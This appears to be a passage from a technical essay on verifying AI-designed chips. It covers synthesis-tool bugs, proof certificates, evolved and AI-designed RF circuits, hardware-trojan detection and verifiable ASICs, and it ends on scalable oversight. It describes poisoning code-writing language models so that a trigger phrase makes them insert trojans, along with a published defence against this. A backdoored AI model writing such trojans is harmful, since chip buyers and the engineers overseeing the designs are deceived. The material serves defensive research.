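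Engineers can benefit more from diverse designs by deliberately asking for them. Li and colleagues had a model list the behaviours that a contract left open, then write five different designs. For each ambiguous problem, at least two of the five behaved differently. An engineer could find where the designs differ and ask the customer which behaviour is right. Knight and Leveson had also doubted that separate development would produce enough diversity by chance, and suggested looking for common failures systematically.

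An outside reference model is better still where one exists, because other people wrote it for other purposes. The RISC-V simulator Spike, whose developers had no part in the AI's design decisions, exposed the jump bug in Verkor's processor. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (2026) points out that such references are common in benchmarks, but Li and colleagues note that new designs often have none. If the AI writes a reference model from the same request as the design, it can put the same misreading into both.

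An engineer should also decide what the request means and own the specification, which the AI should not be able to change after a design fails. Reddi and Tschand suggest having the AI explain each assertion, link it to a requirement and give examples of behaviour that would violate it. They add that a correct explanation is harder to produce than a plausible one. An engineer who saw a list of the values the counter produces would probably notice the sixth. None of the studies above measured how many shared misreadings engineers catch in this way. Even so, this step is hard to do without, because only the customer can say whether the counter should have five values or six.

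Deterministic tools are good for the final check of whether a design matches its assertions. A proof tool shares no training data with the model, and a confident explanation can't change its result. But it would still pass the six-value counter, because that design matches its assertions.

### "Self-verifying" agents

*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises press releases and product briefs from the main suppliers of chip-design software. Cadence and Synopsys describe agents that generate RTL and testbenches (Synopsys's is called AgentEngineer), and Siemens describes workflows that cover RTL creation, verification planning and debugging.

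In *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust*, Siemens promises that its deterministic engines will check every decision its agents make. In the main example, an agent works overnight to calculate the delay and power of a library of standard cells under many conditions. Siemens claims that this is more than ten times faster, but it doesn't report how many errors the agent made or how many the engines caught.

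The approach is plausible for this task because the physics of the circuit determines the right answer and the engines can calculate it. It is less plausible for RTL written from an ordinary request, because no engine can calculate what the customer meant. A supplier could test the approach on RTL by giving its agent requests that are easy to misread and counting how many wrong designs pass the agent's own checks.

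## From verified code to a physical chip

Even a correct proof of the right property covers only the RTL. Synthesis, layout and manufacture can all introduce errors, and each check engineers use to catch them relies on at least one assumption.

### Checks after the RTL

| Step | What can go wrong | Check | What the check takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | The tool changes or drops logic | Equivalence checking between RTL and netlist | The checker reads the RTL correctly, and real gates behave like their logical models |
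| Placement and routing | Added gates change the function, or wires touch or break | Equivalence checking again, then a comparison of the layout with the netlist | The extraction program recognises every transistor and connection |
| Timing | Signals arrive too late or too early | Timing analysis | The delay figures and the engineers' description of the clocks are right |
| Preparation for manufacture | Shapes are too thin or too close together to print | Design-rule checking | The factory's rules cover every shape that would fail |
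| Manufacture | A defect breaks a gate or a wire | Test patterns on every chip | Real defects behave like the faults that the patterns target |

Equivalence checking ignores gate delays, so it can't detect a signal that arrives late. It also leaves out other physical effects. Reddi and Tschand mention crosstalk, in which a signal on one wire disturbs a neighbouring wire, and variation between manufactured chips.

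Timing software accepts a path from one flip-flop to the next as fast enough if

flip-flop delay + logic delay + setup time ≤ clock period,

where the setup time is how long the data must be stable before the clock ticks. At 1 gigahertz, the clock period is 1,000 picoseconds. A path with a flip-flop delay of 50 picoseconds, a logic delay of 900 and a setup time of 40 passes with 10 to spare. If heat slows the logic by 5%, the total becomes 1,035 and the second flip-flop may store the wrong bit. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis for several combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation.

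Data can also arrive too early. If a flip-flop receives a new value before it has safely captured the old one, it may store the new value a cycle too soon. Slowing the clock doesn't fix this, as it can when paths are too slow, so layout tools add delay cells to short paths.

Engineers can tell the timing software to ignore a path they believe the circuit never uses. If they are wrong, the software will miss a real fault, just as a wrong assumption can hide a bug from a model checker.

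Tests of the finished chip often assume that a defect leaves one wire stuck at 0 or 1. In the fast carry formula, (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)), suppose the wire for "a AND b" is stuck at 0. Setting a and b to 1 exposes the defect, because the carry should be 1 but comes out as 0. Software works out these test inputs and their expected outputs from the netlist. If the netlist contains a design error, the expected outputs will reflect it, so every chip can pass. The tests also target random defects, not deliberate changes made at the factory.

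### How much of one chip the proofs covered

One AI-written chip has an unusually detailed public record of these steps. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey directed a group of Claude agents for five weeks to produce a small RISC-V processor and a data-routing network. Hickey submitted the design to Tiny Tapeout, which manufactures many small designs together.

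The agents used Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel rechecks every proof. The kernel checked the step from the specification to some of the generated circuit descriptions. The project relied on SAT-based equivalence checks from the Verilog onwards. In the first submission, 288 of the 902 flip-flops came from the Lean work and 614 from RTL that the agents wrote directly.

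The final layout has 11,212 logic cells. About 62% came from the agents' own RTL and 13% from Lean. Layout tools added the remaining 25% to fix timing and distribute the clock, including 1,267 delay cells for signals that would have arrived too early. A delay cell outputs the same bit it receives, so equivalence is easy to prove.

Synthesis also correctly removed one of four arithmetic units generated from Lean, because the design had permanently disabled it. Any proof about that unit therefore doesn't apply to any part of the chip. Hickey treats semiconductor physics as outside the proofs, and expects the first physical chips in May 2027.

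### Bugs in the tools

Synthesis tools are large programs with bugs of their own. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools*, Herklotz and Wickerson (2020) tested four of them with a program called Verismith. It generates random but valid Verilog, runs a synthesis tool on it, and uses an equivalence checker to compare the netlist with the original code. If they differ, Verismith reduces the code to a small example that still triggers the fault. Slides for a talk on the project (Herklotz and Wickerson, 2019) show this loop running 50,000 times.

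Yosys, Vivado and XST produced some netlists that didn't match the code, while Quartus Prime did not. Vivado and a development version of Yosys also crashed on valid code. Herklotz and Wickerson reported eleven bugs, and the developers had fixed six of them by publication.

Later projects found more bugs in synthesis tools. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to find code in a design that has no effect on its output. The method adds or deletes code there, synthesises the original and modified versions, and looks for differences in behaviour. In five months the team reported 15 bugs in Yosys, Vivado and Quartus, and developers confirmed nine as new. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (2025) reports 18 valid bugs found in three months.

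Most of the Vivado bugs listed in *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) made synthesis crash or fail, which delays a project but can't put a fault in a chip because synthesis produces no netlist. A wrong netlist is more dangerous, though an equivalence check would normally expose it, as it did for Verismith.

All of these studies tested FPGA tools, mostly on code that few engineers would write, so they don't show how often an ordinary design triggers a bug. Designs by AI systems might trigger bugs more often than designs by people. For example, a system that tries thousands of versions of a circuit and keeps the smallest would favour a version from which synthesis had wrongly deleted some logic.

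The equivalence checker can also misinterpret the code in the same way as the synthesis tool. One of the 18 bugs involved zero-width signals. Their behaviour is undefined, so a simulator may treat one as 0 while Yosys treats it as unknown. If the same software reads the code for synthesis and for the equivalence check, both steps may interpret it differently from the original proof. Hickey's chip has some of this risk because the project used Yosys for the equivalence checks, and LibreLane, its open-source layout software, also uses Yosys for synthesis.

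Placement and routing tools have received less attention. In *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson wrote that they knew of no earlier work that tested these tools directly. They point out that the tools run after most verification is over and that people can't realistically inspect the output.

### Proofs that another program can recheck

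Proof tools can have bugs too, but engineers don't have to trust a tool if it supplies a certificate, which is evidence that a simpler program can check. For a property that fails, *Circuit-Based Program Verification* (2026) describes a certificate that lists the stored bits and inputs in each clock cycle. The checker replays those cycles to confirm the violation.

For a property that always holds, the certificate can be an inductive invariant, such as "the count is at most 5" for the three-bit counter. The tool may take days to find an invariant for a large design, but the checker only has to repeat the three short checks of a proof by induction.

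A SAT solver can do these checks and provide a certificate of its own, which lists the rules it derived on the way to a contradiction. To check a derived rule such as "x and y can't both be 1", a separate program, the checker, sets both to 1 and follows the consequences through the earlier rules. If it reaches a contradiction, the new rule is valid. The checker never has to guess, so it can be far simpler than the solver.

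Certificates are harder to produce when a tool simplifies the circuit before proving anything, because the invariant then describes the simplified version. Researchers solve this with a witness circuit, an extended version of the original that has an ordinary invariant. For example, a proof by k-induction may depend on the counter's last two values. A witness circuit can add flip-flops that remember the previous value, so a one-cycle check is enough. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (2024) shows that for one common simplification, a witness circuit for the simplified design also works for the original.

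The hardware model checking competition, a contest between proof tools, now requires entrants to produce certificates and validates them. A 2025 paper by Froleyks and colleagues, cited in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026), introduced certificates to the competition. Checking them takes extra time, but better methods have reduced that time. The checker in *Stratified Certification for k-Induction* (2022) has three independent parts, and certification on competition problems was 2.46 times as fast overall as with its predecessor.

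*Circuit-Based Program Verification* notes that researchers still disagree about the best format for certificates showing that a property holds. A certificate covers only the circuit and property given to the verification tool. Competition problems arrive in a simple circuit format, so their certificates don't show that the translation from the original SystemVerilog was correct.

### Compilers with a proof

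Another way to deal with synthesis bugs is to prove once that the compiler preserves the meaning of every program it accepts. *Formal Verification of Hardware Synthesis* (2013) describes such a compiler for a small hardware language called Fe-Si. The proof covers the translation to a simple form of RTL. A separate OCaml program then writes this out as Verilog, and ordinary tools handle the remaining steps.

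Lutsig, another verified compiler, handles the step after Fe-Si. It translates a subset of Verilog into a netlist for FPGAs, so a property proved about the code also holds for the netlist. To prove the translation correct, its developer first had to define mathematically what each Verilog statement does. If that definition differs from a simulator's, the proof and the simulation describe different circuits.

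Translation is also a weak point for proofs about existing Verilog. In August 2026, Hickey found no general public tool for importing Verilog into Lean. *QiMeng-TheoremV* (November 2026) describes a translator from RTL to a form that can be used in Lean proofs, but the translator relies on Yosys to read the code.

Users of a verified compiler still have to trust the proof kernel, the definition of the language, the models of the gates, and all of layout and manufacturing. Verified compilers also tend to optimise less than commercial tools, and Fe-Si's developers call theirs "lightly optimizing". For most chips, it is probably more practical to let an unverified tool optimise freely and then prove its output equivalent to the RTL. However, each new netlist then needs a new proof, which may be too hard for the checker.

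### Thompson's evolved circuit

All these proofs assume that a wire carries either 0 or 1 and that gates affect each other only through wires. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) let a search program design a circuit without enforcing either assumption.

The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one using a 10-by-10-cell corner of an FPGA, with no clock or outside components to measure time. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than one cycle of the slower tone, so many people thought the task impossible.

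The program began with 50 random settings for the cells. It loaded each into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and gave higher scores to circuits whose average output voltage differed more between the tones. It then combined and altered high-scoring settings to make the next 50. After about 4,100 rounds, the best circuit's output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The experiment took two to three weeks.

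Thompson then held cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that such cells might act through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

A logical proof about this circuit would be worthless, because those cells would look irrelevant in a netlist and a synthesis tool would delete them. In Thompson's words, the gates "are not being used to 'do' logic". When measured, the circuit was reliable over the 10-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the search, but made occasional errors at 23.5 and 43 degrees Celsius.

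Thompson's paper reports no test on a second chip, although retellings sometimes say that the circuit failed on other chips. Thompson moved the final 50 circuits to another region of the same chip. The circuit that had scored best before the move lost about 7% of its score, while another came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more rounds of the search, performance was perfect again. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that the search would favour circuits that didn't depend on one piece of silicon.

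### Radio circuits that engineers can't easily interpret

In a radio-frequency chip, engineers use physical effects on purpose. They shape metal to guide, combine and filter waves, so they may intend two wires to influence each other. Engineers specify how much of a wave entering at one connection should leave at another, for each frequency.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton searches for these shapes with AI. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, 2023) describes a neural network trained to predict how any flat metal shape on a chip would respond. With it, a search program could try far more shapes than a conventional field simulator would allow. The search produced a "seemingly arbitrary-looking" piece of metal that connects an amplifier to its output. The amplifier delivered about 47 to 89 milliwatts from 30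 to 94 gigahertz and turned 16 to 24.7% of its supply power into added signal power. A later paper from the group, *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design*, combines this search with an AI that chooses the circuit around the metal.

A predicted response isn't enough reason to accept such a shape. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) shows a layout in which adding one square of metal substantially changes how much signal gets through. Neural networks tend to miss such sharp changes, so a search guided by one can settle on a shape that the network wrongly predicts will work. Saha and colleagues therefore use a full field simulator, which solves the equations for electric and magnetic fields, as the final check. They also run it at several points during the search and use the results to correct a group of candidate layouts.

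Engineers use this simulation in place of a proof, then check it against measurements. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) simulated and measured a filter on a circuit board. Their AI could place metal on any square of a 13-by-13 grid, which allows 2^169 layouts. The filter was meant to pass low frequencies and block high ones. Measurements agreed closely with the simulation. The filter lost less than about 8% of the signal's power up to 7 gigahertz and let through less than 1% beyond 9.5 gigahertz.

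Zhou and colleagues also scanned the electric field above the metal to see how the filter worked. At low frequencies, the field followed a continuous path from input to output, as in an ordinary transmission line. Near the cutoff, standing waves appeared, and at higher frequencies the field stayed closer to the input. They say this behavior "somewhat" matches that of a conventional filter, so engineers could partly understand the design after measuring it.

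A frequency sweep is much stronger evidence that a simple metal filter works than random tests are that an adder works. The filter's response to a mixture of frequencies is the sum of its responses to each one, so no rare combination can trigger different behaviour. A sweep can still miss a narrow resonance between two measured frequencies. Amplifiers are harder to test because their response also depends on signal strength.

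Zhou and colleagues designed and tested their filter only up to 10 gigahertz. Many filters of this general kind start to let signals through again at higher frequencies, so anyone who needed to block a 20-gigahertz signal would have to simulate and measure the filter at that frequency.

### Which machine-made designs proofs can cover

Proofs can cover PrefixRL's adders, even if they look strange, because PrefixRL could only choose how to combine carries, and ordinary tools built the circuits from standard gates. Proofs can also cover VerCore and VerTQ, because Design Conductor delivered them as clocked RTL. AlphaChip's placements change delays but not logic, so timing analysis matters most for them.

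NVCell is a borderline case because it lays out the transistors inside the standard gates. A program can compare the transistors and connections with the intended circuit, but the delay of each gate has to come from electrical simulation and measurement. The timing analysis of every chip that uses those gates depends on these delays.

Thompson's circuit and Sengupta's amplifiers fall outside the digital rules because the searches that produced them could use physical effects that a netlist leaves out. Engineers can keep an AI's designs within the rules by accepting only clocked RTL, requiring every feedback loop to pass through a flip-flop, and letting only the usual tools choose gates and draw the layout. A simple program can check the first two conditions, and would have rejected Thompson's circuit because its feedback loops had no clock.

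Many products, such as phones, need both kinds of circuit. For the radio part, a customer should ask which frequencies, temperatures and signal strengths the designers measured, and on how many chips.

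## Detecting hidden malicious circuits

Simulation and proof work best against accidental faults, which nobody has tried to hide. Whoever inserts a hardware trojan wants the chip to pass its tests, so passing them is weaker evidence that the chip is safe.

### How a trojan gets into a chip

A trojan usually has two parts, a trigger that detects a rare condition and a payload that then does the harm. Random tests are unlikely to produce that condition, just as they would almost never produce the 32-bit code that activates the packet-summing feature in Verkor's network switch. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides trojans into four types, depending on whether they change what a circuit computes, leak information, stop the chip from working or make it perform worse.

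A trojan can enter at almost any step. Someone could poison the AI that writes the RTL by planting bad examples in its training data. A compromised synthesis or layout tool could add gates that the RTL doesn't contain. A supplier could hide a trojan in a licensed block. A factory could change the layout before making the chip.

Anyone who buys a finished chip has to trust all of these parties. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 report that about 98% of the microelectronic components in defence systems are ordinary commercial products. Some newer products combine several small chips, called chiplets, in one package. The chiplets may come from different suppliers, and *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues, 2026) warns that one malicious chiplet can undermine the others.

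Which checks can help depends on where the trojan enters the design. If a synthesis tool adds gates that change the circuit's behaviour, the netlist no longer matches the RTL, and an equivalence checker from another supplier should expose the difference. But if the trojan is already in the RTL, a correct netlist will contain it too, and the check will pass.

A proof that an adder is correct also rules out any trigger that makes it give a wrong sum. For other digital circuits, proving a complete set of properties would give similar assurance, if engineers can write such a set.

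### Trojans written by AI

There is no known public case of an AI designer inserting a trojan unprompted. The review by Knechtel and colleagues and an overlapping one, *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026), both describe AI-written trojans, but in those cases people had requested them or poisoned the model. In one competition, people with little hardware experience got AI agents to insert serious trojans. The lack of known unprompted cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because neither review was meant to find them and companies keep much of their AI-written RTL private.

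A poisoned model behaves normally until a request contains a particular word or phrase, and then it writes a trojan. A company can filter the training data only if it trains the model itself.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, describe a defence that works while the model is writing. It assumes that attackers hide their phrases in wording that doesn't affect the circuit's function, such as "the code should be clean". A small second model reduces each request to its functional requirements, for example "8-bit synchronous counter". The main model then scores every possible next piece of code twice, once for the full request and once for the reduced one. The system combines the two scores as follows:

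final score = reduced score + w × (full score − reduced score), where w = e^(−1.5D).

D measures how much the two sets of scores differ overall. If the scores agree, D is 0 and w is 1, so the model follows the full request. If D is 2, w is about 0.05, and the model mostly follows the reduced request, which should no longer contain the phrase.

Yang and colleagues tested this on three language models with about 7 billion parameters each, after poisoning 5% of the training examples. Without a defence, the models wrote the trojan for about nine in ten requests that contained the phrase. With the defence, the rate fell to 2.16% on one set of design tasks and 1.39% on another. With the best older defence for each set, the rates were 23.93% and 11.90%. On the larger set, the defended models' designs passed their functional tests at least as often as those from unpoisoned models.

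The result depends on the assumption about where attackers put their phrases, which holds for the published attacks but may not hold for future ones. The defence also does not protect against a model that inserts trojans when the request contains no such phrase.

### Searching a design for suspicious logic

A trojan's trigger seldom affects anything, so one way to find trojans is to look for logic that is nearly unused. FANCI, a program from Columbia University, does this without running the design's tests. For each input that feeds a signal, it estimates how often flipping that input would change the signal. Flipping one input of an AND gate changes the output only when the other input is 1, which is half the time, while flipping either input of an XOR gate always changes the output. FANCI flags signals whose inputs almost never affect them.

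Harmless logic can look like a malicious circuit. In the circuit that recognises the 32-bit code in Verkor's switch, flipping one bit changes the result only if the other 31 bits match, which happens for about one in two billion random inputs. In one test circuit of 70,162 gates, the detection tool FANCI flagged 706 gates, including the five that belonged to a trojan. An engineer has to examine each flagged gate and decide whether the design needs it.

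FANCI's developers have also questioned how well standard test sets predict performance against a real attacker. In *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) therefore tested FANCI on circuits from a red team, a group that plays the attacker.

Information-flow tracking looks for leaks instead of rare activity. An engineer marks a secret, such as an encryption key, and the places it must never reach. Software then works out which signals the secret can influence. For example, if a gate computes x AND k, where k is a secret bit, its output reveals k only when x is 1. A formal tool can check every input this way, so it can find a leak without anyone having to guess what triggers it.

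In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used this method on a deliberately flawed version of the OpenTitan security chip and found a path that let software read parts of an encryption key. The method needs the RTL and an accurate list of permitted flows, because some flows from the key are legitimate, such as the one to an encrypted message. It isn't meant to detect trojans that shut a chip down, and analysis of the RTL alone misses leaks through physical effects such as power consumption.

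### A detector trained on examples

TrojanLoC learns to recognise trojans from examples. A language model trained on RTL turns each module's text into a list of numbers that represents its content. A second program, trained on modules already labelled clean or trojaned, uses these numbers to classify new modules. To get enough examples, Xiao and colleagues took about 4,000 clean designs and had GPT-4.1 write four trojaned versions of each, one for each type of effect. They removed comments and signal names that would have revealed the trojans.

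In tests on 4,407 modules, the detector achieved F1 scores of up to 0.99 for trojaned modules and between 0.93 and 0.96 for clean ones. The F1 score combines the share of trojans caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

The score of 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because about 80% of the test modules contained trojans and a program that called every module trojaned would score 0.89. The false-alarm rate is a better guide to how the detector would perform in practice. Out of 1,000 such modules, 800 would be trojaned and 200 clean. If the detector catches 99% of the trojans and 99% of its alarms are right, it wrongly flags about 8 of the 200 clean modules, or 4%.

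Since GPT-4.1 wrote all the trojans, the detector may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style. That would make it less useful for AI-written designs, where a language model also writes the harmless code. The August 2026 review by Knechtel and colleagues shows that learned detectors do far worse against adversaries who adapt to them.

TrojanLoC can also rank the lines within a module by how suspicious they look. Xiao and colleagues report that the real trojan lines consistently ranked in the top 3 to 5%. In a 1,000-line module, an engineer could start with the 30 to 50 highest-ranked lines instead of reading everything.

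### What an alarm means when trojans are rare

In real designs, trojans are presumably much rarer than in a test set. Suppose one module in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 99% of bad modules and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. For a million modules, the expected results are:

| | Bad modules | Clean modules |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. In general, if a share b of modules is bad, the detector catches a share s of them, and it raises false alarms on a share f of clean modules, the share of alarms that are real is

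sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

With a false-alarm rate of 4%, as in the TrojanLoC estimate, only about one alarm in 400 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

Investigating 10,098 alarms at one hour each would take an engineer about five years. Checking them with a second detector that has the same error rates would leave about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones if the two detectors' errors were independent, but detectors trained on similar examples probably share many errors.

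By the table's figures, a module that raises no alarm is almost certainly clean, but only if the detector catches 99% of the trojans that attackers use. The rate of one bad module in 10,000 is also an assumption, since nobody knows the true rate. Bad modules may also come in groups, because a poisoned model could insert trojans in many designs. After one confirmed case, engineers should recheck everything that model wrote.

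### Testing and inspecting finished chips

The buyer of a commercial processor usually has neither its RTL nor a chip known to be trojan-free. COVERT tries to trigger any trojans by causing rare events inside the processor. Hasan and colleagues first ran ordinary programs on a simulated open-source processor and recorded which internal signals were rarely active. A language model then identified the event each signal represented, such as a misaligned memory access, and wrote a short program to cause it. If the program failed, the model received the error and tried again.

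Processors that run the same instructions tend to have many of the same rare events, so the programs should also work on a processor whose design the buyer can't see. Hasan and colleagues tested this on two other open-source processors, Marocchino and PicoRV32, where they could measure the result. The programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events (83%) in Marocchino and 86 of 101 (85%) in PicoRV32. For triggers that needed several events, the rate in Marocchino ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the processor.

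These figures measure how many possible triggers the tests activated, not how many trojans they caught. Once a payload starts, someone still has to notice its effect. A wrong sum is easy to notice by comparing it with a reference model's output, but a slow data leak may not be.

Power measurement can reveal a trojan that doesn't change any output, because its gates still use electricity when they switch. Engineers run the same programs on a suspect chip and on trusted chips, then compare how much power each chip uses. Hasan and colleagues note that most such methods require both trusted chips and enough knowledge of the design to make a trojan's gates switch. Other methods compare many untrusted chips and look for ones that behave differently. That can expose a few altered chips in a batch, but if the trojan is in the design, every chip has it and none stands out.

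Engineers can also put a chip under a microscope and compare it with its layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023), the largest published test of this kind in the sources here, examined four chips from progressively smaller manufacturing processes.

A red team made ten small changes per chip so that the chip and its layout file no longer matched. The other researchers then milled and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope.

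Software then lined up the images with the layout file and cut out a picture of every standard cell. It looked for signs of logic in places where the layout had only filler, and compared each remaining cell with others of the same type.

| Process | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
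| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Only 0.015% of the cells caused a false alarm, but only 7% of the alarms were real. That is manageable here because a person can check 554 pairs of pictures fairly quickly.

The three missed changes were all on the 28-nanometre chip, where the red team had replaced one kind of cell with another. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, suggests in CASA's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning could improve detection. Some changes may still go undetected, since *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) reports that certain cells with different functions look alike in such images.

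The method is also slow for large chips. The researchers imaged just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip in 36 hours. At that rate, a single microscope would need more than three years to image an 800-square-millimetre AI processor. Because the preparation removes most of the silicon, engineers can inspect only a sample of chips and must assume the rest are the same.

### When the design itself is in doubt

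Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of trojans. This makes sense for a company that trusts its designers but not its factory. But if an AI has put a trojan in the RTL, the layout will contain it too, and the images will show only that the factory printed the layout correctly.

| Method | What it needs | Use when the design is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of nearly unused logic | RTL or netlist | Can flag rare triggers, along with harmless logic |
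| Information-flow tracking | RTL and a list of permitted flows | Can find or rule out specified leaks |
| Learned detector | RTL and labelled examples | Can find trojans similar to the examples |
| Activation tests | A working or simulated chip and a way to recognise wrong behaviour | Can expose a trojan if its trigger fires and someone notices the effect |
| Power measurement | Usually trusted chips | Little use if every chip contains the trojan |
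| Microscope images | A trusted layout | None, because the chip and layout match |

For an AI-written design, engineers must therefore rely mostly on the first four methods and on proofs against the specification. Of the four, only information-flow tracking can rule anything out, and it covers only the secrets and destinations engineers have listed.

### Planted flaws in hacking competitions

Hardware hacking competitions show how these methods work on a realistic chip. At Hack@DAC and related events, organisers plant security flaws in a design and give participants the full RTL, the specification and test software. Paria and colleagues describe their work at three such events in 2024 and 2025, all of which used flawed versions of OpenTitan.

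Different methods exposed different flaws. Simulation revealed that an encryption block didn't properly erase its keys and that debugging functions stayed on in finished products. A formal proof tool found that software could read the key of another block. A program that scans code for common mistakes helped uncover a missing integrity check on the memory used at startup. GPT-4o flagged a fixed setting that turned off a protection against power measurement. Coverage-guided random testing exposed a random-number source whose failure signals never changed.

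Different methods found some of the same flaws. For example, formal proof, the code scanner and GPT-4o all flagged the same error in the logic that erases secret data. But Paria and colleagues conclude that no single method covers every kind of security flaw. They also treat each warning as only a possible flaw until a simulation or a formal counterexample confirms it.

The paper doesn't report what share of the planted flaws the team found. Participants also knew the design contained flaws, so a warning was much more likely to be real than in an ordinary design. The organisers based the flaws on known types of security weakness, while a trojan's author can choose something less familiar. The competitions are therefore better evidence about which methods complement each other than about how often engineers would find a real trojan.

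### Checking a chip's results instead of its design

Engineers can sometimes use a chip safely without finding out whether it contains a trojan. In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues propose having an untrusted chip prove that each of its results is correct, and having a second, trusted chip check the proofs. (An ASIC is a chip made for one job.) The trusted chip can be slower and come from an older factory, because checking a proof takes much less work than doing the computation.

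The proofs work because two different polynomials are equal at only a few points. Suppose the untrusted chip outputs x² + 6x + 6 as the expansion of (x + 2)(x + 3). The correct answer is x² + 5x + 6, so the two differ by x and are equal only when x is 0. If the checker picks x at random from 0 to 100 and does the arithmetic modulo the prime 101, it has a 100 in 101 chance of catching the error. A larger prime makes the chance of missing it much smaller.

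Wahby and colleagues' system, Zebra, treats a computation as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime, and represents the values in each layer by a polynomial. The checker sends the chip random challenges, and the chip's answers reduce a claim about the final layer to a claim about the layer before it. These reductions continue back to the inputs, which the checker already has.

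For a computation with d layers of G operations, |y| outputs and a prime p, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong result is less than

(⌈log₂ |y|⌉ + 5d log₂ G) / p.

With 20 layers of 1,024 operations, 1,024 outputs and a prime p near 2^61, this limit is 1,010/p, or less than one in 10^15. It holds for any trigger and payload, whether an AI designer inserted the trojan or someone added it at the factory. Engineers still have to trust the checker and the description of the computation, so the AI under suspicion shouldn't write either.

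Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. Zebra beat running the whole computation on a trusted chip only if the trusted factory was more than a decade behind the untrusted one and the computation naturally consisted of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. In those cases, it was up to about three times better on a measure that combined energy, chip area and speed. The checker also needs data computed in advance, supplied on a hard drive that the operator must replace periodically. Wahby, Ji and colleagues (2017), in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, later pointed out that such comparisons had left out the work of preparing this data.

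The chip could also leak its inputs while returning correct results. Wahby and colleagues therefore require that the untrusted chip connect only to the checker, and suggest a way to shut the system down if the chip gives wrong answers or stops responding. The method suits some cryptographic and numerical work, but comparisons, operations on single bits and memory lookups take much more computation to prove, and ordinary processors such as VerCore do these constantly.

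## What chip verification suggests for overseeing other AI work

Wahby and colleagues proposed a checker that can accept correct results from an untrusted chip. People who supervise AI would like something similar for code, proofs, research and advice that they can't fully evaluate. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker system can be a person, or an AI that people have more reason to trust.

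Chips are a favourable case for checking AI work. Every gate has an exact definition, so a precise statement about a circuit's logic is either true or false. Engineers have decades of experience with tools that test such statements, and companies pay people to look for faults because faulty chips are so expensive to replace. A method that works poorly on chips will probably work even worse where these advantages are missing. But chips are harder in one respect, because they are difficult to repair once made. A software company can tolerate checks that miss some faults because it can watch its program in use and fix it.

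### When checking can replace understanding

Engineers can accept one of PrefixRL's strange adders without understanding it because four conditions hold. Each has failed for some other circuit.

| Condition | How the adder meets it | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted specification | Everyone agrees what a sum is | Instruction-set manuals left out the timing that Meltdown and Spectre exploited |
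| A sound checker | Equivalence checking covers every input | Testbenches with full line coverage passed faulty designs |
| Independence from the designer | PrefixRL wrote neither the reference circuit nor the checker | One AI misread a request and put the same mistake in the counter and its assertion |
| A model of the world that holds | Ordinary clocked gates behave like their logical models | Thompson's evolved circuit relied on physical effects that a netlist leaves out |

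Reddi and Tschand discuss all four problems for chips. Applying the conditions to other fields is an analogy, except where someone has directly compared those fields with hardware.

Even for chips, people may disagree about what a specification means. Reddi and Tschand mention a false-advertising case over AMD's Bulldozer processors, which AMD settled. The processors worked, but the two sides disagreed about what counts as a "core", a question no proof tool could have resolved.

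### Ordinary software

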